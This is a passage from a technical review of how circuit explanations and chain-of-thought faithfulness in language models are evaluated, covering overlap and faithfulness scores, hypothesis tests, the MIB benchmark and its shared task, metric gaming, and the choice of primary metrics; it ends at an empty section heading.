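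Overlap would be a weak measure even with a perfect reference, because it counts every part equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 99. Their Jaccard index is 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98. But if the connection missing from the second circuit is the one that brings in the prompt, that circuit can't do the task.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found cases almost this extreme in GPT-2 small. The smallest circuit from edge attribution patching (EAP) that contained at least 90% of the components in the published IOI circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the greater-than task scored 51%. The IOI result may partly reflect a gap in the published circuit, which lists no MLPs although the model needs them, so a search could recover nearly every listed head and still lack essential components.

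On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 connections, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact ablations than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced EAP-IG as an improvement on EAP, think EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP.

Researchers also use overlap to judge whether a model handles two tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues tested this by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. Component overlap had a correlation of 0.87 with faithfulness in these cross-task tests, partly because circuits with little in common fail on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap was much less informative. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country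 circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both results. Hanna and colleagues suggest that researchers publish an importance score for each connection, so that later comparisons can give more weight to the more important connections.

These experiments use faithfulness as the standard for evaluating overlap, so they can't show that the more faithful circuits contain the true mechanism. But they show that a search can recover most of a published circuit and still return one that doesn't work.

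### Random circuits and hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison into formal tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher rejects only if the data would be unlikely (here, a probability below 5%) if the claim were true.

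Three strict tests take as their null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict this:

- Equivalence: the circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts, so neither is consistently better.
- Independence: after the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt has no statistical relationship with the intact model's score.
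- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one would in over 90% of cases. To get irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits, including one for induction, in which a small model continues a repeated pattern, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

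| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, X-Proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, sequence reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results are a useful check because they show that the tests accept circuits that are correct by construction. A failure is harder to interpret because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the others would pass. A circuit can also pass because there were too few data to expose a fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and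 independence tests miss one.

Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal.

Two more lenient tests reverse the burden of proof by taking as their null hypothesis that the circuit is nothing special. In the sufficiency test, the null is that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass. They built each random circuit by adding random paths between input and output until it reached a chosen size.

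The IOI and greater-than circuits contain only about 3% and 1% of the model's connections, but they passed even against random circuits with 90% of them. The induction and Python circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the connections. However, large random circuits are easier to beat than their size suggests. If each connection had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, the chance of including all 963 connections in the IOI circuit would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴. Nearly every random circuit would therefore lack at least one of these connections, and a single missing connection can be enough to break a circuit. Beating random circuits shows that the IOI circuit is not an arbitrary selection, but not that it is complete or correct in its details.

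The other lenient test, partial necessity, compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random one of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from outside the circuit being tested, but the Python circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

Shi and colleagues also found that, with counterfactual activations, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, even though the model includes the circuit. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, which is another reason to treat the reversed ablation test as a secondary measure.

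### Many explanations of one small network

A circuit that beats random circuits may still have an equally good alternative. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper from the group that studied unstable circuits, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives by training networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

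They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. In the XOR network, neither the location nor the algorithm was identifiable:

- Many different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly by themselves.
- For any one of these circuits, several ways of labelling its units as logic gates fitted the activations.
- Both of the XOR algorithms that they tested had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.
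- Each of these algorithms fitted perfectly at several different places in the network.

A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has two hidden units, h₁ = A + B and h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and any value above 0.5 counts as 1.

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

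Two readings fit every row. In one, h₁ computes "A or B", h₂ computes "A and B", and the output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. In the other, h₁ has already computed XOR, with 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no, and the output copies that result.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. If the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but copies in h₁ from (1, 1), the output is 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1. Under the first reading, "A or B" is still true and "A and B" is still false, so it correctly predicts 1. Under the second, the copied h₁ means "no", so it predicts 0. Interchange tests are therefore stricter than checking that a label fits the activations. But in the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, more than one algorithm reached perfect IIA on every variable. The reversible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained networks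 are an extreme case of the same problem.

It isn't clear how far this result extends to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test has few chances to tell two explanations apart. A language model accepts far more inputs, but it also has far more sub-networks and possible algorithms, and nobody can list them all.

Some of the rival circuits may also have passed only because the test was incomplete. Méloux and colleagues accepted a circuit if it reproduced the network's outputs, which tests only faithfulness. A completeness test would rule out rivals that each contain only half of a redundant pair.

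One reply is that several valid explanations can coexist. Explanatory pluralists in the philosophy of science point out that explanations often answer different questions or simplify at different levels. For example, an account of which attention heads copy a name doesn't compete with an account of which neurons help them. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such harmless cases by fixing both the question and the type of simplification. Their rival explanations disagree about which algorithm a network runs or which parts of the network run it.

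They also discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation need only predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. Two explanations can then differ and both be acceptable if they agree on what the user needs to know. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs on prompts like those already tested, but it doesn't help with removing a behaviour that one explanation locates in head A and another in head B. If the heads are redundant, disabling just one of them won't remove the behaviour.

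Accepting several explanations at once is also hard to defend when they lead to different predictions about the prompts. Mahale's IOI circuits, for example, agreed on which prompts they got right only slightly more often than chance. If uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or a framework in which an explanation must pass several complementary tests. The most useful test to run next is one for which the surviving explanations predict different results, because only such a test can eliminate rivals.

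## Benchmarks that rank methods by one score

Most researchers who propose a new way of finding circuits test it on one or two tasks, with prompts, ablations and measures they choose themselves. Readers then can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better method or an easier test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, standardizes most of those choices. Mueller and colleagues designed it to compare methods for finding explanations, and two public leaderboards rank the methods by their average scores.

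### What MIB fixes

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the connections that a model needs for a task. In the causal-variable track, it has to find where the model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carry in addition. Both tracks use four tasks:

| Task | Example | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | A prompt in which Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
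| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Colour questions | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" (four choices) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| School science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?" (four choices) | Easier set: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B. Harder set: Llama 3.1 8B |

The circuit track covers only models that do well on the task, since a model that can't do it has no mechanism to find. Researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic extensively, and Mueller and colleagues added the other two tasks because those had been studied less. A method tuned on a few familiar tasks may not work elsewhere. The causal-variable track has one more task, which asks for the country, continent or language of a city.

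Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts. For a science question, one counterfactual reorders the answer options so that the correct letter changes from D to B. The benchmark therefore scores all entrants with the same replacement activations, which removes one of the methodological choices that Miller and colleagues found could shift a score.

Entrants can develop their methods on public data, but the organisers determine the ranking by running the uploaded circuits on a private test set. The IOI prompts in that set use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

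### Why MIB has two circuit scores

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model perform a task. Others wanted to find every component that affects performance, including those that make it worse. A circuit with a normalised faithfulness of 1.4 does well by the first standard, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. By the second standard, it is as far from the full model as a circuit that scores 0.6.

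MIB therefore has a separate score for each goal. Both combine the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, so that an entrant can't gain by picking one convenient size:

- The circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best.

Suppose method A finds circuits that score 0.6 over the smaller half of the size range and 1.4 over the larger half. Its CPR is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.4, or 1.0. Its CMD is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4, because scores below 1 and scores above 1 both add to the distance.

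| Method | Faithfulness, smaller half | Faithfulness, larger half | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

CPR gives A and B the same score, although only B matches the model, and it ranks C first. CMD ranks B first but gives A and C the same score. Only CMD measures faithfulness in the sense of matching the model, but it compares averages over prompts, so errors on individual prompts can cancel before the distance is calculated.

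MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. The last size is the full model, which always scores 1. To estimate the area, MIB averages the values at each pair of neighbouring sizes, multiplies each average by the gap between the two sizes, and adds up the results.

This calculation gives small circuits very little weight, because half of the size range is above 50% and only a twentieth is below 5%. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 5% and matched the model perfectly from 10% upwards, its CMD would be only 0.07. Yet researchers usually hope to find small circuits. The published IOI circuit, for example, has about 3% of the model's connections.

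The same arithmetic explains the scores of random circuits, which have a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. A method would get these scores if it recovered none of the model's performance at every size up to 50%, because the area under the line from 0 at half the model to 1 at the full model is 0.25. A CPR of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a random circuit recovers a quarter of the model's performance.

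MIB also needs a common measure of size, because some methods select connections and others select components or single neurons. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. In GPT-2 small, where a component's output has 768 dimensions, including one dimension counts as including 1/768 of each of those connections.

### Results for circuits

The strongest method overall was EAP-IG. To estimate the effect of replacing a connection's value, plain edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the value by the gradient at the original prompt. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes between the original value and the replacement. Suppose the output is max(0, a − 1), and the replacement lowers a from 3 to 0. The output falls by 2, but the gradient at a = 3 is 1, so EAP estimates a fall of 3. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is 2/3, which gives the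 right answer, 3 × 2/3 = 2. EAP-IG approximates this average with five steps.

These are some of the CMD scores, for which lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Gemma 2 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Colour questions, Gemma 2 | Easier science, Llama 3.1 | Harder science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
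| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Neurons chosen by integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Across all 11 pairs of model and task, EAP-IG's CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. On new prompts in the private test set, its CMD was within 0.01 of the public one for every pair. Selecting neurons worked much worse than selecting connections, partly because selecting a neuron also includes a share of all its outgoing connections.

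EAP-IG's CPR ranged from 0.98 to 3.20. The highest value, for IOI in Gemma 2, means the circuits' average preference for the right name was more than three times the model's. Such circuits would be a poor account of Gemma 2, but the same method got a CMD of 0.04 on this task. The two scores come from different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues keep the connections with the most positive estimated effects for CPR and those with the largest effects in either direction for CMD.

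EAP scored better with counterfactual activations than with mean ablation on all 11 pairs. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also ablates with counterfactual activations, so those searches use the same ablation they are scored with. The order reversed in a separate check on a small network trained to contain a known IOI circuit. With mean ablation, EAP had a 0.78 chance of giving a connection in the true circuit a higher importance score than one outside it, compared with 0.73 with counterfactual activations. One small network is not enough evidence to decide which is better, but the reversal suggests that part of the gap in CMD comes from matching the benchmark's ablation.

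On the known circuit, exact ablation of each connection, which the gradient methods only approximate, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random importance scores. It had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but a poor one in Qwen2.5, 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer prompts because it is slow. They also note that estimates made one connection at a time may be imperfect predictions of what happens when many are ablated together.

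### Results for causal variables

The second track scores most tasks by IIA, the share of swaps after which the network answers as the algorithm predicts. It compares five ways of choosing what to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activation space. Three others learn which units to swap from a ready-made set of SAE features, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or single activation dimensions, which MIB calls neurons. The simplest swaps the whole activation.

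The Llama 3.1 scores below are averages over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. For the two sets of questions, the variable is the position of the right answer in the list of choices.

| Method | Colour questions | Easier science | Carry in addition | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 74% (84%) | 54% (65%) | 75% (83%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 69% (82%) | 47% (58%) | 68% (80%) |
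| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 72% (83%) | 37% (56%) | 62% (74%) |
| Selected SAE features | 58% (65%) | 55% (67%) | 38% (55%) | 64% (72%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 47% (72%) | 35% (45%) | 53% (62%) |

DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it is the only method that learns its directions by training on the proposed algorithm. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative, because the same program selected both. SAE features did worse than neurons in all four columns, even though researchers train SAEs to get better units. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs, and a different SAE might do better, since some designs kept concepts apart better than others in SAEBench.

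Average and best-layer scores can rank methods differently. When the variable was the answer letter on the easier science questions, swapping Llama's whole activation scored 100% at the best layer and DAS scored 99%. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 88% and swapping the whole activation scored 68%. Swapping the whole activation works well where it holds little besides the answer, but DAS can also isolate the answer in layers that hold other information. The average reflects this ability, but it is also lowered by layers where the model may not hold the variable at all. The best-layer score avoids that problem, but taking the highest of many scores tends to make a method look better than it is, so readers need both figures.

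This track discards prompts that the model gets wrong. Gemma 2 answers 79% of the easier science questions correctly, so the track drops at least a fifth of them for that model. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the track to include prompts the model gets wrong, as CMD in principle does for circuits.

### The shared task and the neuron results

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition in 2025 using MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams, eight of them for finding circuits.

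One team averaged the importance scores from three gradient methods and a fourth method that learns which connections to prune. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG, but both had a CMD of 0.03. The circuits therefore performed the task more strongly but did not visibly match the model any better. The team entered only three of the 11 model-task pairs.

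Another team repeated the search on resampled prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign. This addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. The method's CMD was close to EAP-IG's on most pairs, but on colour questions in Llama 3.1 it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. That method's CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on IOI in Qwen2.5.

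Small differences from the older methods mean little here. Arad and colleagues label all their results as private-test scores, but their figures for the older methods exactly match those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test set. On the private set, exact ablation had a CPR of 2.39 for IOI in GPT-2 small, not the 2.30 in the competition's table, so the winning score of 2.43 leads by 0.04 rather than 0.13.

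In the causal-variable track, a single team improved on the earlier scores with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Entries that use non-linear maps need a comparison with an untrained network, because Sutter and colleagues used such maps to align algorithms even with untrained networks.

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested another search method, RelP, on MIB's Llama 3.1 tasks. RelP freezes the model's non-linear operations at their values on the current prompt, so it needs only one gradient calculation. Its average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's and lower than EAP-IG's 0.10. Arora and colleagues nevertheless call RelP the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark. They reported only the best of several RelP variants and didn't compare it with the entries in the shared task.

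The MIB test used connections between attention heads and MLPs, so it isn't relevant to the paper's main claim that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. The evidence for that claim comes from a separate benchmark on subject–verb agreement. SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the search used integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. A ranking of neurons against SAE features can therefore depend on the search method used.

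The definition of a neuron mattered even more. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the MLPs' internal activations as neurons instead of the dimensions of the MLPs' output. MIB's causal-variable track takes its "neurons" mostly from the residual stream, so the two studies don't test the same units.

The shared-task organisers kept the leaderboards open for new entries after the competition ended in November 2025. Each leaderboard ranks methods by their average score over models and tasks. The circuit leaderboard also has a column that applies a sigmoid function to each score before averaging, which maps it to between 0 and 1 and stops one extreme value from dominating. For CMD, this turns a perfect 0 into 0.50 and a random circuit's 0.75 into 0.68, shrinking the gap between them from 0.75 to 0.18.

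### When a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested this on explanations that highlight input words in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They reached near-optimal scores on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two ERASER metrics, without making the highlights any more faithful. On ordinary text, neither the model's predictions nor its highlights changed.

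The method works because text with words removed looks different from ordinary text, so a model can respond to it differently. In the earlier "Forest" example, the answer's probability was 0.90 on the full question, 0.85 on the highlighted words and 0.20 on the rest. Suppose someone alters the model so that it detects the incomplete texts and returns 0.90 for the highlights and 0 for the rest. Sufficiency improves from 0.05 to a perfect 0, and comprehensiveness rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the highest value possible, even though the highlighted words are the same. Hsia and colleagues also made the highlights encode the answer, which inflated scores on EVAL-X, a second set of metrics designed to prevent such tricks.

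This trick wouldn't work on MIB, because the organisers supply the model and entrants can't alter it. But entrants can still aim for whatever a score rewards. Conmy and colleagues found that a search that maximised the logit difference returned IOI circuits several times as confident as GPT-2. CPR also rewards circuits for being more confident than the model.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a less adversarial case in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, which Sun (2026) reprints in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The study asks whether training a model to score better on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on others. Four of the metrics alter the written reasoning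 and measure the change in the probability of the original answer:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning off before it reaches the answer.
- Adding a mistake puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest.
- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols such as dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part without changing its meaning and lets the model write the rest.

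The first three metrics count the reasoning as faithful if the probability falls, and the fourth, paraphrasing, counts it as faithful if the probability stays the same. A fifth metric checks whether the answer changes after the model is trained to forget the knowledge behind a step.

For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

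Training on one of the four text-altering metrics improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had moved the other scores at random, about 36 would have improved, so some of the improvement transferred, but unreliably. The gains were also small, averaging 0.01 to 0.02 for most target metrics on a scale from −1 to 1.

Training on the adding-mistakes metric made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model does well on the first by reacting to changes in its reasoning and on the second by staying steady. Training on the forgetting metric improved the other scores more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions, though the second count leaves out one model and training method that had done badly.

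The conflict between metrics increased when Sun and colleagues merged two versions of Llama 3.1, one trained on early answering and one on filler tokens. On science questions, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38. The average shift under paraphrasing, which should be 0, moved further from it, from −0.022 to −0.040. Someone who saw only the early-answering score would report that faithfulness had tripled.

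Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of these metrics is valid, since nobody knows the model's true reasoning. So we can't tell from their results which of the improved models became more faithful. Training also changes the model, so a higher score could mean that the model now relies more on what it writes. A circuit search doesn't change the model, so a higher score can come only from choosing different parts. In both cases, a gain on the target metric is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a gain on a metric that wasn't optimised.

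### The case for a shared standard

Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. They chose to reward methods that locate a mechanism precisely and confirm it by intervention. They mainly argue that, without common tasks and metrics, nobody can tell whether a new method is an improvement. Miller and colleagues' measurements support this argument, since they show that the effects of ablation choices are large enough to hide a real difference between methods or create a false one.

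MIB has also separated methods clearly. The gap between EAP-IG and random circuits is far too large to come from a favourable choice of prompts, and it appears in four models and on tasks that no one had used to develop the method. The poor result for SAE features is also useful, because researchers who introduce a new SAE have little incentive to compare it with plain neurons, and a common benchmark makes that comparison routine.

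The circuit track has no completeness score for real models. Mueller and colleagues doubt that the reversed ablation test can provide one, because it is too easy to pass. They included the network with the known circuit partly to test completeness, since a method does well there only if it finds all the true connections.

MIB's organisers intend to revise the benchmark as the field develops. Some improvements would need no new experiments, because the organisers already measure faithfulness at each of the ten circuit sizes. If they spaced the sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale before calculating the area, a circuit with 1% of the connections would count about as much as one with 10%. Publishing the ten values beside the average would let readers choose the range of sizes they care about.

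## Reporting a primary metric with secondary measures

MIB's organisers choose the score for all entrants, but researchers who publish a single circuit must choose their own primary metric from many measures that often give conflicting results.

### Why one measure decides

If researchers calculate many measures, one may look good by chance. Suppose a circuit's true faithfulness is 0.80, a score of 0.85 counts as success, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single measurement has a 16% chance of reaching 0.85. If a researcher takes five measurements with independent errors and reports the best, the chance rises to 58%, and the reported score averages about 0.86. Measures calculated on the same prompts share some of their errors, so chance usually inflates the result less than in this example.

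Selecting an ablation or metric, whether deliberately or unconsciously, can inflate the reported score much more, because these choices change the score systematically. In Mahale's multiplicity study, for example, the choice of metric strongly affected how often a search produced an acceptable circuit.

Medical researchers dealt with this problem long before interpretability researchers did. ICH E9, a 1998 guideline on the statistics of drug trials, recommends that a trial should generally have one primary variable, chosen in advance for its relevance to the trial's main objective. Under the guideline, changing that variable after the researchers know who received which treatment is almost always unacceptable. CONSORT 2025, the current checklist for reporting randomised trials, includes the prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, with the exact measurement, form of analysis and method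 of aggregation for each. In a circuit study, these three details could be the logit difference, the circuit's share of the model's value, and the ratio of the averages.

Secondary measures can also suggest what to study next, but a good secondary result can't make up for a claim's failure on the primary metric. Keeping primary and secondary measures separate matters even more for circuits than for drugs, because a researcher can rerun an ablation test in minutes, changing the settings until it succeeds, which nobody can do with a drug trial.

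### Faithfulness with accuracy beside it

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle show how a secondary measure can change the interpretation of a primary one. They looked for the circuit that makes a model predict a word for a person or a thing. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a person such as "engineer" is likely, while after "The bridge was flooded by the", a thing such as "storm" is likely. Neither sentence has a single right answer, so they measured the average logit of 401 to 450 person nouns (depending on the model) minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

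To test a circuit, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence, restored the circuit's connections to their values on the "inspected" sentence, and measured how far the preference moved towards a person. If the preference is −1.0 on the "flooded" sentence, 2.0 on the "inspected" sentence and 1.6 after the restoration, faithfulness is (1.6 + 1.0) ÷ (2.0 + 1.0), or 0.87. They made faithfulness the primary metric because Hanna and colleagues had shown that accuracy alone can't identify a good circuit. They used accuracy, here the share of pairs on which the preference has the right sign, as a secondary measure.

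They ranked the connections in each model on 500 pairs of sentences and tested circuits of increasing size on at least 3,800 others. They kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%:

| Model | Connections kept | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 0.940 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 0.973 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 0.976 |

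The faithfulness scores are close to 0.85 because the search stopped there. Circuit size is more informative, at 1.74% of Qwen's connections and between 7% and 13% of the other models'. The sizes are approximate because the search tried only a limited set of them, with widening gaps in between. Llama's score of 0.921 suggests that a somewhat smaller circuit would also have passed.

Accuracy was useful when Punzo and colleagues repeated the search with names instead of common nouns, for example pairing a person's name with that of a place or company. In Llama, a circuit of 1,358 connections had a faithfulness of 0.968 but an accuracy of only 0.810. Its average effect was nearly the same as the model's, yet it had the wrong preference on about one pair in five. A circuit of 6,143 connections raised accuracy to 0.951, but its faithfulness was 1.538, so it exaggerated the model's preference by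 about half. Punzo and colleagues list this second circuit as the best because it has the highest faithfulness, although the first circuit's score is much closer to 1.

They also tested the original circuits on sentences from another dataset, again with names as the possible answers. The full models had accuracies of 0.84 to 0.94, but the circuits had only 0.05 to 0.52. The faithfulness values printed beside these accuracies are 0.86 to 0.92, the same as on the original task. The new sentences have no matched counterfactuals, which the faithfulness formula requires, so the researchers probably carried the old values over. Someone who read only faithfulness, the primary metric, would conclude that the circuits transferred well.

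Other secondary checks gave the circuits more support. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while it stayed at 0.58 or above for every other set of 20 the researchers tried. However, the connection into the first MLP was among the most important, and in GPT-2 small that MLP matters for almost any task. Ablating the same 20 connections on an unrelated task would show how much of the damage is specific to animacy.

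### Size at a fixed level of performance

OpenAI researchers reversed this arrangement in November 2025 by holding performance constant and making circuit size the primary metric. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, setting most of the models' weights to zero (as many as 999 in 1,000), to find out whether such models have simpler circuits than ordinary, "dense" ones.

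They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside it was replaced with average activations. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. The primary metric was the geometric mean of the number of connections in each circuit across the 20 tasks. Circuits of 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100, compared with an arithmetic mean of 505, so one huge circuit can't dominate the result.

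Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. The researchers varied the target loss and found roughly the same ratio, so the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing a target of 0.15.

This metric suits the comparison between the two kinds of model, but it measures how well a circuit performs the task rather than how closely it matches the full model. Gao and colleagues therefore checked the opposite ablation, removing the circuit from the model, and performance dropped severely. This result is informative because the circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the model.

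They also used one circuit to predict a failure in the intact model. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list as if it weren't nested. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because this test involves no ablation, it doesn't share the weaknesses of the main score.

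Gao and colleagues call circuit size, their primary metric, only a proxy for interpretability, and say that full confidence in a circuit's faithfulness will eventually require some form of causal scrubbing. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

### A metric that ranked two models the wrong way round

Researchers can also test candidate metrics against an external criterion before choosing a primary one. Jia, Benton and Easley did this for written chains of thought in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026). One property they wanted to measure was necessity, meaning that the model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

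Their first candidate used KL divergence to compare the model's answer probabilities in an ordinary run with its probabilities when the answer could not draw on the reasoning. A large difference should mean that the answer depends on the reasoning. Their second candidate used gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token, then took the reasoning's share of the total sensitivity. If the sensitivities add up to 3 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer itself, the share is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

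For the external criterion, Jia and colleagues used difficult science questions on which adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a good metric should rate Qwen3 as more faithful. The gradient measure did, but the KL measure rated DeepSeek as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant. They then made the gradient-based metrics primary for their training experiments and moved the KL results to an appendix.

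A related KL measure, of how much the answer still depends directly on the prompt, was also flawed because it rose and fell with the little uncertainty that remained when a model was nearly certain of its answer. The gradient version changed much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues still consider the KL measures useful for models whose weights are unavailable, because these measures don't require gradients.

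The external check gives good reason to distrust the KL measure, but weaker reason to trust the gradient measure. Two models provide only one ranking, which an irrelevant metric would get right half the time. Statistical significance doesn't solve this, because it comes from many questions asked of the same two models. The gradient share may also rise simply because a model writes more, since each extra token of reasoning adds to the total. Testing the metrics on several more models, with reasoning of similar length, would address both concerns.

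### Choosing after seeing results

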